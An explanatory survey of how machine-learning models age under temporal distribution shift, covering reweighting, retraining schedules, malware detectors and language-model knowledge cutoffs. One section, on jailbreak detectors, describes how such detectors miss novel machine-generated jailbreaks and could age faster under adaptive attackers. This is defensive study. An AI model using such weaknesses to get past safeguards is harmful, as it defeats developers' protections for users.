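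A team can give older periods less weight instead of dropping them at a sharp cutoff. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) derives the best weights for a distribution that changes through many small random shocks. The expected extra loss has one term for shift and one for sampling noise. If noise dominates, it is best to pool all the data. If shift dominates, it is best either to rely mostly on the latest period or to let the weights decline exponentially with age, depending on how the shocks persist.

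Jeong and colleagues tested this on the yearbook photos from the Wild-Time benchmark by refitting only the last layer with the new weights. Forward accuracy rose from 80.9% to 84.0% for an ordinarily trained network. Nine of the other ten methods also improved, some by very little. The main results don't include a last layer refitted with equal weights, so part of the gain may come from the refitting rather than the new weights.

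They also predicted the volatility of 15 stock market indices from 2006 to 2012, updating a linear model every week. Their weights beat both pooling and a window of the latest ten weeks, but did no better than simple exponential weights. A team with little time could reasonably start with exponential weights.

Sometimes a team can label only a fixed number of cases but can choose which ones. By the formulas above, new data is always the better choice when sample sizes are equal. Thomas and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on records of software vulnerabilities. In all 20 combinations of test year and number of labels, the model did better with labels from the latest year than with the same number spread over all earlier years, by 2.63% on average.

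### Is the difference real?

Suppose the lender tests an old and a new model on the same 2,000 loans. On 1,780 of them, the models are either both right or both wrong. Only the new model is right on 120, and only the old model is right on 100, so the new model's accuracy is 1.0 percentage point higher (20/2,000).

Only the 220 disagreements contribute to this difference. If b and c are the numbers of loans that only one model gets right, and N is the total, the standard error is:

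$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} = \frac{\sqrt{219.8}}{2000} = 0.0074$$

The standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.74 points. It would be about 1.0 point if the models were about 88% accurate and the lender had tested each on a different set of 2,000 loans. Testing both on the same loans lowers the standard error because both models tend to get the hard loans wrong, and those shared mistakes cancel in the difference.

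The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 2.5 points. It includes both zero and a loss of 2.4 points, so the lender can't conclude either that the old model is worse or that it is as good.

To show that the models are practically equal, the lender needs an equivalence test. Before looking at the results, it chooses the largest difference it could ignore, say 2 points. It then checks whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and 2. (This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit.) Here the interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2, so the lender has shown neither a loss nor equivalence and needs more test cases.

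With 5,000 loans and the same proportions, the 95% interval would be 0.1 to 1.9. The lender could then conclude both that the old model is worse and that the difference is small enough to ignore.

"No significant difference" between the old and new models is evidence of transfer only if the confidence interval for the difference is narrow. The easiest way to get that result is to use a small test set. In a test set of 100 loans, there might be 8 that only the new model gets right and 3 that only the old model gets right. The new model is then 5 percentage points more accurate, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 11.4 points.

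A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) counted a difference between retraining policies only if it was statistically significant and exceeded two points. In one set of 54 comparisons, nine differences were significant, but all were below 1.5 points.

These intervals account only for random variation in the choice of test cases, so the lender still has to repeat the comparison with other random seeds and other periods.

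### Old and new models in hospitals

In their 2022 study of intensive-care records, Guo and colleagues also compared the networks trained on 2008–2010 with others trained on 2008–2016 and on 2017–2019, testing them all on the same held-out patients from 2017–2019. They resampled those patients 10,000 times to get intervals for the differences in AUROC.

Adding the data from 2011–2016 raised the AUROC by up to 0.049. But the resulting model still scored up to 0.071 below the one trained on 2017–2019, even though the sample sizes and splits imply that it learned from 2.4 to 3 times as many patients, depending on the task. For predicting deaths and the need for a ventilator, however, the older data were sometimes as good as the new. This fits the trade-off above, since a larger sample should outweigh a small shift.

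For sepsis, the researchers also estimated what would happen to 100 new patients if doctors acted on every predicted risk above 10%:

| Training years | Missed cases, out of 11 | False alarms, out of 89 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The oldest model is clearly the worst. To choose between the other two, the hospital would have to decide whether catching one more case is worth six more false alarms. Using a different risk threshold for each model could also change the ranking.

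Guo and colleagues point out that the model trained on 2017–2019 data is a best case, because a hospital would not have had those labels when the patients arrived. In 2017, a hospital would realistically have used the model trained on data up to 2016.

A hospital that can't keep retraining a whole network could use one encoder for many tasks and retrain only the output layers. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, tested how well such models last. They trained an encoder to predict the next day's medical codes in Stanford patients' records, froze it, and fitted a logistic regression to its output for each task. They compared this with a logistic regression on indicators of which codes and test results appeared in a patient's record. They trained both models on data from 2009–2012.

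The frozen encoder's AUROC fell less than the simple model's on two tasks. For predicting long hospital stays, it fell by an average of 1.3% in later years, against 4.5% for the simple model. For predicting transfers to intensive care, it had fallen by 3.3% by 2017–2021, against 8.0%. For readmission within 30 days, however, the encoder's AUROC fell more (7.3% against 4.4%). The encoder did at least as well as a network of the same design trained separately for each task, except that its probabilities were less accurate on two tasks in the latest years.

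In a second experiment, the researchers trained the output layers on patients up to 2019 and the encoders on different amounts of data, including one encoder trained only on records from 2009–2012. Transformer encoders gave better predictions for 2020–2021 when they were trained on more patients. But the larger training sets also contained later records, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment therefore can't show whether a hospital needs only a new output layer or whether the encoder also gets out of date.

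### Why old weights can hurt

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that a network that starts from already trained weights often ends up worse than one that starts from random weights. They split image datasets in half at random, so there was no shift between the halves. One network trained on the first half until it stopped improving, and then on all the data. The other trained on all the data from random weights.

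The table gives accuracy on held-out images for one of the two training algorithms used. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photos in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains images of house numbers.

| Model and dataset | Random start | Start from old weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron, CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 36.1% |
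| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the ResNets reached the same training accuracy whichever way they started, so checking only training accuracy would have missed the problem. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to cause it. Logistic regression was barely affected, probably because its loss has a single lowest point that training can reach from any starting point.

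Ash and Adams also tried many learning rates and batch sizes. With some of them, a network started from the old weights did as well as one started from random weights, but training took about as long as it did from scratch, and the final weights had little correlation with the old ones.

One likely reason is that a network that has already fitted the first half gets much larger gradients (the signals that tell it how to change its weights) from the unseen half. Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, multiplies the old weights by a number λ below 1 and adds a little random noise:

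$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \text{noise}$$

Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident but mostly preserves its predictions. Both halves of the data then produce gradients of similar size, and the network still trains faster than it would from a random start.

These experiments used neither data augmentation nor a falling learning rate, both of which are standard. Verwimp and colleagues used both, and the gap shrank but did not disappear. When they added two classes to a network trained on eight classes of CIFAR-10, continuing from the old weights gave 81.4% accuracy, while training from scratch gave 83.3%. On a set of product photos, continuing from the old weights did slightly better (74.9% against 74.6%).

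They then used shrink and perturb, added the penalty described earlier, sampled the easiest and hardest old images less often, and lowered the learning rate faster. With these changes, training from the old weights matched training from scratch with up to 2.7 times less computation, and the final model was often more accurate. Their tests added new classes or a new type of photo rather than data from a later period, so a team would need to check the result on its own time-ordered test.

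Which remedy works may also depend on the network. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) also tested networks trained on half the data and then on all of it. Penalties on the weights were enough for most small networks but did not help VGG-16, a larger one. Shrink and perturb, resetting the last layer, and a new method of rescaling the weights all worked better on VGG-16.

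In all these tests, the old data were still correct. If the task has changed, the old weights can also encode wrong answers, which researchers call negative transfer. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem in systems that learn by trial and error. Fine-tuning works when the new task resembles the old one but can mislead the system when it doesn't, while starting from random weights is safe but discards what the system has learned. The method briefly tries the alternatives in the new environment and uses a statistical test to choose where to start. A lender could do something similar by training one model from the old weights and another from random weights, then comparing them on held-out new loans.

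### Why old weights can help

The comparison between old and retrained models changes when new labels are scarce. In *Seq-to-Final*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024) created sequences of four periods by altering images step by step. The last period had 4,000 labelled images, and the three earlier ones had 16,000 in total. They also used real yearbook portraits grouped by decade. The table gives accuracy in the last period, averaged over 12 network designs. The reference model was trained on 20,000 images from the last period, which a team would not have in practice.

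| Change between periods | New data only | Pooled | Old data, then fine-tuned | Old data, then output layer, then all layers | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, then swapped labels, then rotation | 54% | 51% | 58% | 58% | 66% |
| Rotation, then noise, then swapped labels | 54% | 19% | 61% | 64% | 66% |
| Rotation in a direction that depends on the class | 59% | 57% | 63% | 63% | 72% |
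| Redder images at each step | 55% | 65% | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| New subtypes within each class | 40% | 48% | 51% | 51% | 55% |
| Yearbook portraits | 82% | 86% | 89% | 93% | – |

Fine-tuning an old model beat training on new data alone in every row, by 4 to 12 points. Pooling was much less reliable. In the second row, the labels were swapped only in the last period, so four-fifths of the pooled images had outdated labels, and accuracy fell to 19%. An old network was still useful in that case because it had learned to recognise the objects, and only their names had changed. Fitting the output layer first worked best there.

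This is consistent with Ash and Adams, who compared old weights with a fresh network trained on just as much relevant data. Ji and colleagues compared them with a fresh network that had only 4,000 images, or one that also learned from outdated images. Teams with few recent labels usually need the old weights, which help less when recent labels are plentiful.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether it helps to learn from the past periods in order. Fine-tuning on each period in turn gave the best result on the portraits, 94%, but methods that use the order had no consistent advantage over training on all the old data at once. Their artificial changes, such as swapping all the labels at once, are much more abrupt than most real ones.

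### When should a team retrain?

A team that decides to retrain also needs a schedule. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies on 1.35 million loans from an online lending platform. They used decision trees, not a neural network, to predict defaults in each year from 2010 to 2018.

The fixed model was trained only on loans made before 2010. The recalibrated model was the same, but each year the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match the previous year's defaults. They retrained the rolling model every year on the latest three years of data. Under the drift-triggered policy, they updated the model only when the inputs had changed enough, and either recalibrated or retrained it depending on the size of the change and the model's recent performance. They assumed that retraining costs 5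 units and recalibration costs 1.

| Policy | Mean AUROC | Mean calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrated every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrained every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Drift-triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

Recalibration made the probabilities more accurate but left the AUROC unchanged, because it keeps borrowers in almost the same order. The drift-triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years, and kept 88% of the rolling model's advantage over guessing. At the stated rates, those three actions account for 7 of the policy's 12 cost units. The other 5 are probably for initial training, which is not counted in the fixed model's cost.

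The result makes the drift-triggered policy look better than it should, because Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the drift and performance they observed in 2010–2018, the same years they used for the test. A lender in 2010 could not have done that, so this is look-ahead leakage. They also concluded that the policy made performance steadier from year to year than annual retraining did, but the intervals for the two overlap almost entirely.

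The fixed model may also look worse than it should. The data begin in June 2007, so it was trained on less than three years of loans from a new platform. Some of the rolling model's lead may therefore come from having more data rather than newer data.

Dasari's study is less favourable to drift-triggered retraining. It simulated data streams and compared a regular retraining schedule with two reactive policies, using a linear classifier that could be retrained only a limited number of times. For models that stayed fixed between retrainings, the regular schedule beat both reactive policies after abrupt and gradual changes, by 9 to 16 points on artificial data. One reactive policy retrained when the error rate crossed a threshold, and it used a large share of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the real change came. The other used a statistical change detector, which tended to miss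 gradual change. The reactive policies did better only when the data alternated between two states.

The retraining schedule mattered much less when the model updated after every case. All the policies then scored within one point of never retraining. But updating after every case requires the correct label immediately after each prediction, and a lender doesn't have it that soon.

Training time can also waste part of a retraining budget. In one of Dasari's settings, a team could retrain every 500 steps, but a new model took 520 steps to train and deploy. A retraining that starts at step 500 is still running at step 1,000, so the team has to wait until step 1,500 to start another and uses only half its budget.

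Some tasks need little retraining. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) examined models that each forecast many related series, such as the sales of different products. Periodic retraining was as accurate as continuous retraining and cut computing costs by up to 75%. For some series, not retraining at all was best.

### The effect of cost and late labels

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that the best schedule depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and the model's future performance. A simple calculation shows how these interact. Suppose a model loses a fraction a of its accuracy each month, the lender makes N decisions a month, each mistake costs v, and retraining costs C. If the newest usable labels are d months old when a model goes into service, and the lender retrains every T months, the average model is d +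 T/2 months out of date. The monthly cost of ageing and retraining is then:

$$\frac{C}{T} + N v a\left(d + \frac{T}{2}\right), \qquad \text{which is lowest at } T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{N v a}}$$

The best interval between retrainings is about eight months if the model makes 5,000 decisions a month, each mistake costs $400, accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points a month, and each retraining costs $60,000. If retraining cost a quarter as much, the interval would halve.

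The label delay d doesn't appear in the formula for T, so under steady drift a lender should retrain equally often whether its labels arrive late or promptly. But no schedule can remove the loss caused by the delay. With a 12-month delay, even constant retraining leaves the model 1.2 points below where it would be with current labels. Retraining every month instead of every eight months would recover only about a third of a point, worth roughly $7,000 a month, and would cost over $50,000 a month more.

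The delay also limits the lender's options after an abrupt change. If the lender changes its loan policy in January, it will have no complete outcomes under the new policy until the following January. Until then, every retrained model learns from loans made under the old policy. When the first new outcomes arrive, there will be too few to train a network from scratch, so fine-tuning the old one or replacing its output layer is the better choice. Training from scratch becomes competitive only as more outcomes accumulate.

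## How fast do malware and jailbreak detectors age?

Most of the shifts described so far, such as the warming of the sea, had nothing to do with the model. But malware authors have a reason to change whatever a detector recognises, so a small shift can greatly reduce the detector's accuracy.

Suppose 10% of new apps are malware and a detector catches 80% of them. Attackers then replace half of the caught apps with versions that the detector misses. This changes only 4% of all apps, but the detector now catches 40% of malware instead of 80%. Its accuracy falls by 4 points, the most that the total variation bound allows for a shift of this size. In ordinary drift, the model usually gets some of the new cases right, so accuracy falls by less.

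Past drift also predicts future drift less well when people react to the detector. An archive of old malware shows how malware writers responded to the detectors of their time. None of them was trying to evade a detector trained years later, so a test on the archive can't show what they would do once that detector was in use. Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate evasion as an artificially induced worst case of concept drift, and they did not test it.

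Malware developers change their code to evade detectors, but they also add new functions, and harmless apps change with each version of Android. Studies of malware over time measure the combined effect of these changes.

### Four years of Android apps

In the four-year *TESSERACT* test described earlier, Pendlebury and colleagues trained a linear detector and a neural network on Android apps from 2014 and never updated either model. Both used the same 10,000 inputs, such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. The table gives each year's area under time, which is roughly the average monthly F1.

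| Detector trained on 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Neural network | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Both detectors failed mainly by missing malware. Over the four years, the linear detector missed 13,251 malicious apps, nearly two-thirds of the total, and raised 3,201 false alarms on about 180,000 harmless apps. In the first two years, the share of its alarms that were correct stayed fairly steady while the share of malware it caught fell. We would expect this if new malware increasingly resembled harmless apps in the features the detector uses, whether or not malware writers intended that.

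Training the detectors on a higher share of malware helped little. Raising the share from 10% to 55% reduced the number of malicious apps the linear detector missed from 13,251 to 10,409, but its false alarms rose to 12,053. Its area under time over the four years rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. The network improved slightly more, from 0.49 to 0.53, with 20% malware in training.

### How much do new labels recover?

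The same study compared the unchanged detectors with versions updated every month. Some updates used every new app, and others used only the apps the detector was least sure about.

| Apps labelled each month | Labels over four years | Linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Least certain 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Least certain 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Least certain 10% | 20,127 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
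| Least certain 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Retrained with all the labels, the detectors came close to the F1 they reached when the researchers shuffled all five years together (0.85 and 0.84), so most of the loss was avoidable and did not come from a harder task. The unchanged detectors reached only about 60% of the fully retrained detectors' score, although part of that gap may be because the retrained detectors had more training data.

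Labelling 1% of the apps recovered almost half as much performance as full retraining. That is about 42 apps a month, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day by hand. Labelling 25% would take it about 13 days a month. The simulation assumes that every label is correct as soon as the month ends, but its labels came from antivirus verdicts that had had time to settle. A real team would make some labelling mistakes that the simulation leaves out.

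McFadden and colleagues found that detectors aged similarly on newer apps. They compared conventional detectors with DRMD, a network trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct decisions, which are larger for malware and for later apps. The scores below are areas under time for detectors that were trained on the year before the first test year and used the same kinds of input as above.

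| Test years | New labels a month | Best conventional detector | DRMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 2015–2018 | 400 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 2022–2023 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 2022–2023 | 400 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The best conventional detector scored 0.64 over 2022–2023, the same as the *TESSERACT* network in its first two years, so these results give no sign that detectors age more slowly on newer apps. New labels added 11 to 29 points, more than the roughly 2 to 8 points between the two kinds of detector. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences may be chance. With a much smaller set of inputs and no new labels, DRMD had a clearer lead of 9 to 10 points.

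### Retraining only when the data change

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether a drift detector can avoid some of this retraining. The study used 23,190 samples from five families of Android malware. Its models were used to tell these families apart, not to tell malware from harmless apps.

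They sorted one family's samples by date and divided them into batches of 50. For their best retraining trigger, they fitted a boundary around the typical samples in one batch and counted how many samples in the next batch fell outside it. They retrained the model if the ratio of outliers to other samples changed by more than a set amount. The trigger needs no labels, though the retraining does.

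| Neural network | Average accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 82.5% | 100% |
| Retrained when the trigger fired | 94.9% | about 65% |
| Retrained on every batch | 96.7% | 0% |

The gain from retraining is probably overstated. Each time they trained a model, the researchers tried up to 100 settings and kept the one that scored best on that batch's 40 test samples. The model retrained on every batch was tuned to every test set, while the fixed model was tuned only to the first. The researchers acknowledge that they tuned on the test set and call the results an upper bound. They argue that the comparison is still fair because they tuned all the models the same way, but this overlooks the difference in how many test sets each model was tuned to.

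They also didn't compare the trigger with a regular schedule that retrains equally often. Avoiding 65% of the retraining means retraining on about every third batch, which might have worked just as well on a regular schedule. In Dasari's simulations, a regular schedule usually beat reactive ones on the same budget.

### Do Windows and PDF detectors age more slowly?

Pendlebury and colleagues concluded that drift is much weaker in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps. They suggested this is because the PDF format is stable and Windows changes more slowly than Android.

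For Windows, they trained decision trees on the first three months of 2017 and tested them on the next 21 months. The area under time was 0.80. The score fell in January 2018 and then settled at a lower level, but this isn't good evidence of ageing because the dataset's creators had deliberately added harder malware to the 2018 part. The malware also had to be flagged by at least 40 antivirus programs, against four for the Android apps, and this higher threshold probably excluded many difficult cases.

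The PDF data cover only 14 weeks of 2012. A detector trained on the first four weeks had an area of 0.97 over the other ten, with small dips in two of them. Ten weeks is too short to show much about aging, since the linear Android detector's area also barely changed for its first nine months (0.75, 0.74 and 0.74 in successive quarters) before it fell to 0.62.

### Do detectors built on language models barely age?

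Two papers from 2026 report detectors that hold their accuracy for five years without any training on malware. *Moirae* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026) ran each app for two minutes on a simulated phone and recorded screenshots, the app's menus and buttons, and the system functions it called. Three language-model agents each examined one of these records, and a fourth decided whether the app was malware. *Moirae* compared this system with conventional detectors trained on apps from 2011–2016.

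The strongest of those, CL-Malware, fell from 92.46% accuracy on apps from 2017 to 61.50% on apps from 2021. Moirae stayed between roughly 87% and 92% every year.

This isn't a test of forward transfer, because the language models, which include MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5.1, came out years after the newest of these apps. Zeng and colleagues don't give the models' training cutoffs, but the training data probably include security reports on the malware of 2017–2021 and documentation for the Android functions added in those years. CL-Malware had to predict up to five years ahead, while all five years were in the past for the language models. We would therefore expect the language models' accuracy to stay steady over those years, even if they age quickly on malware written after their training.

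A fair test would use apps that first appeared after the language models' training data ended and track accuracy month by month. Training the conventional detector on apps up to the same date would make the comparison fairer.

The accuracies are also hard to compare because the detectors seem to have been tested on different proportions of malware. The precision, recall and accuracy reported for 2017–2021 as a whole imply that about 25% of Moirae's test apps were malware, compared with about 50% of CL-Malware's. A detector that labelled every app harmless would therefore be about 75% accurate on Moirae's test apps and about 50% accurate on CL-Malware's.

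| 2017–2021 together | Moirae | CL-Malware |
|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Reported F1 | 79.6 | 85.1 |
| Accuracy if half the apps were malware | about 87% | about 85% |
| F1 if half the apps were malware | about 87 | about 85 |

The last two rows assume that each detector would catch the same share of malware and falsely flag the same share of harmless apps as it did in its own test. On an even mix, Moirae's overall lead would be only about two points by either measure. Its lead looks larger in the later years, but the same problem may affect those figures.

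Moirae's accuracy also doesn't show that it caught only about 77% of the malware in the final year. Zeng and colleagues explain that some malicious behaviour didn't occur during the two-minute run.

The second paper, *MARD* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026), has the same problem with dates. It describes a system in which language models direct conventional tools that analyse an app's code. The system's F1 stayed above 84% on apps from 2017 to 2021. But Gemini-3-Pro, a model from late 2025, gave the final verdict, and the system used a list of Android functions also from 2025. Both could contain information from after the apps appeared.

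CL-Malware scored 71.43% on 2021 apps in the *MARD* study, 10 points higher than in *Moirae*, although both studies drew their apps from the same archive. Its measured decline therefore depends heavily on which apps the researchers sampled. On a separate dataset from 2020, CL-Malware beat MARD by 95.97% to 94.35%. These percentages are consistent with a test of about 124 apps, so the difference is probably two apps.

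A late training date isn't enough to explain MARD's accuracy, however. Zeng and colleagues tried several language models for the final verdict on the 2020 dataset, all of them released after those apps. Accuracy ranged from 75% with GLM-4-flash to 94% with Gemini-3-Pro, so the model's ability also matters. The two papers are good evidence that current language models can recognise older malware without examples to train on, but they don't show whether the models would recognise the malware of the next five years.

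### Jailbreaks in 2023

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Some companies screen prompts with a separate detector, which they can retrain much more often than the chatbot. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how such a detector ages, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023.

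One study fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights to detect jailbreaks, using the first month of data, and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, a second detector, retrained every week on its own labels, missed 0.3% over the whole test, compared with about 4% for the fixed one. Retraining on the true labels instead did no better.

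Suppose a service receives a million prompts and 1,000 of them are jailbreaks. At these rates, the fixed detector would miss about 40 jailbreaks and the updated one about 3. Each would also flag about 1,000 harmless prompts, so about half of all alarms would be false even at this strict threshold.

The data probably make the problem look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks reuse 76 prompts from a website where users voted on them. Piet and colleagues drew ten prompts a day, favouring those with many votes or a fast-growing number of votes, and added a different harmful request to each. A typical prompt therefore appears about 40 times. Once the detector has learned to recognise a prompt, the remaining copies are easy to detect, so the 0.3% reflects how well it handles repeated jailbreaks more than how well it handles new ones.

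Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% measures drift in prompts as users looked for ways around the chatbots' own safety training. A detector that attackers were trying to evade could age much faster.

### When can a detector label its own training data?

Self-labelling, also called self-training, works like this:

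1. Train a detector on examples that people have labelled.
2. Use it to label each prompt that arrives during the next week.
3. Add those prompts to the training set, treating the detector's labels as correct.
4. Retrain on the whole set and repeat.

The method gets no new information about the true labels after the first step. It can still help because the detector trains on new prompts that reflect how familiar jailbreaks are changing. If 100 jailbreaks of a slightly new type arrive in a week and the detector recognises 95, the training set gains 95 correct labels and 5 wrong ones. The retrained detector will probably recognise most jailbreaks of this type, which prepares it better for next week's version, which may be slightly different again.

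If the type is so new that the detector recognises only 10 of the 100, the training set gains 90 jailbreaks labelled harmless. Retraining then teaches the detector to let this type through with more confidence. The method therefore works only if drift is slow enough that the current detector gets most of next week's labels right.

Piet and colleagues found the limits of self-labelling by making it harder in several ways. The table shows the share of jailbreaks the detector catches when it flags 1% of harmless prompts.

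| First labels, retraining and data used | Never retrained | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week, weekly | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week, monthly | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One week, every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| One month, weekly, least certain half of prompts | 98.0% | 97.8% | – |
| One month, weekly, output layer only | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

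In every row but the first, self-labelling did slightly worse than no retraining. These were single runs, and the never-retrained score in the first row had an uncertainty of two points, so the individual losses could be due to chance. At a stricter threshold of 0.3%, self-labelling after one week of human labels was better than no retraining when the updates were weekly (97.3% against 95.5%) and about equal when they were less frequent. The gap between self-labelling and true labels was more consistent. Where the study tested both, retraining on the detector's own labels scored 2 to 4 points lower in every row after the first. The new data were still useful, but the detector mislabelled some of them.

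The source of the labels explains why the fifth row seems to contradict the malware results, where labelling only the least certain apps worked very well. Uncertain cases are especially useful when an analyst labels them correctly, but they are also the ones the detector is most likely to mislabel. A team that can get a few human labels should therefore use them on uncertain cases, and a detector that labels its own data shouldn't train on those cases alone.

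Piet and colleagues also tested the self-labelled detector on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were not in its training data. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. If such prompts had arrived in large numbers, the next update would have trained the detector on mostly wrong labels.

To catch new types, Piet and colleagues built a second system that judges a suspicious prompt by its effect on a chatbot instead of its wording. It caught 51% and 79% of the same two kinds, and its performance stayed constant over the ten months. It missed 4.1% of the ordinary jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They suggest using it to flag new types for human analysts, who could then add correctly labelled examples to the first detector's training set.

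## What happens to language models after their training data end?

In pretraining, developers train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They often then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date on which the training text ends. That text comes from many years, so the model does not belong only to the period just before the cutoff.

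### Which period does a language model belong to?

Web pages collected in 2023 include some written in 2016, and even new pages may describe events from that year. People also keep writing about an event for years after it happens, so the training data contain relatively little about the last months before the cutoff.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimated which date a model's knowledge actually reflects. They used perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is:

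$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They defined the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the month whose versions had the lowest average perplexity.

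For three models trained on a public dataset called the Pile, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the copy of Wikipedia that the Pile includes three times. The RedPajama model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched that training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in it were older versions, mostly from web crawls. Software for removing duplicates had missed many of them, sometimes because two copies differed only in their spacing.

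The method finds the version whose wording the model predicts best. A model with an effective cutoff in 2019 may still have learned some facts from a 2023 copy. Cheng and colleagues also rescaled each model's perplexities to run from 0 to 1, so their charts don't show how much better a model fits one version than the others.

### Changed language and lost facts

In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues measured how language models decline on text written after their training data ends. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and a reference model on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018–2019. They tested both on new documents from 2018–2019.

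| Test documents | Older model's perplexity | Reference model's perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 22.45 | 21.11 | 6% |
| Larger news collection | 21.33 | 18.38 | 16% |
| Scientific abstracts | 23.07 | 21.38 | 8% |

The gap grew as the test documents got newer. The differences between the rows are harder to interpret, because the share of the reference model's training text that came from the test years was 35% for the larger news collection but only 6% for the smaller one. A model with 56% more weights had lower perplexity throughout but fell behind at the same rate.

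Performance declined fastest on names and numbers. The older model's perplexity was 110 on words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok". It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document, but 76 the second time if the first was still in the model's context.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tested separately whether models with older training data lack recent facts and whether they are worse at using text they are given. Models answered questions about who held government posts in 2019 much less accurately when their training text ended years earlier. When given a news article with each question, a model trained on text up to 2008 did as well on questions from 2009 as one trained up to 2009 (both had an F1 of 0.47). That comparison covers only one year, so it is weaker evidence than the decline on government posts.

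Old labels can matter more than old pretraining text. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) varied the age of each separately. The researchers took the language model GPT-2, sometimes trained it further on unlabelled text from an early or late period, and then fine-tuned it on labelled data from either period. The table gives F1 times 100 on test data from the late period. The early and late periods were 2015 and 2020 for the tweets, and 1980–1999 and 2010–2016 for the scientific abstracts.

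| Labels | Extra unlabelled text | Party of the politician who wrote a tweet | Type of scientific term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | None | 48.4 | 57.2 |
| Early | Early | 47.5 | 66.4 |
| Early | Late | 50.8 | 66.8 |
| Late | None | 78.0 | 72.5 |
| Late | Early | 76.9 | 75.0 |
| Late | Late | 78.3 | 76.0 |

Newer labels added about 30 points on the tweets, while newer unlabelled text added at most 2.4. On the scientific terms, extra text from scientific papers helped a lot, but its age hardly mattered. These results probably understate the effect of old pretraining, because GPT-2 had already been trained on text written after 2015. Some of the loss on tweets may also come from label shift, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020.

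More recent results show how much the decline depends on the subject. Li and colleagues tested each of their monthly *TiC-LM* models on many kinds of later text. The table gives the rise in perplexity between the current month and later months, after subtracting each month's difficulty. The results are for a model with 3 billion weights, trained on equal amounts of new and old text at each update.

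| Text | Rise in perplexity on later text |
|---|---|
| Documentation for PyTorch, first released in 2016 | 17% |
| General web pages | 15% |
| News sites | 10% |
| Answers on Stack Overflow, a programming site | 10% |
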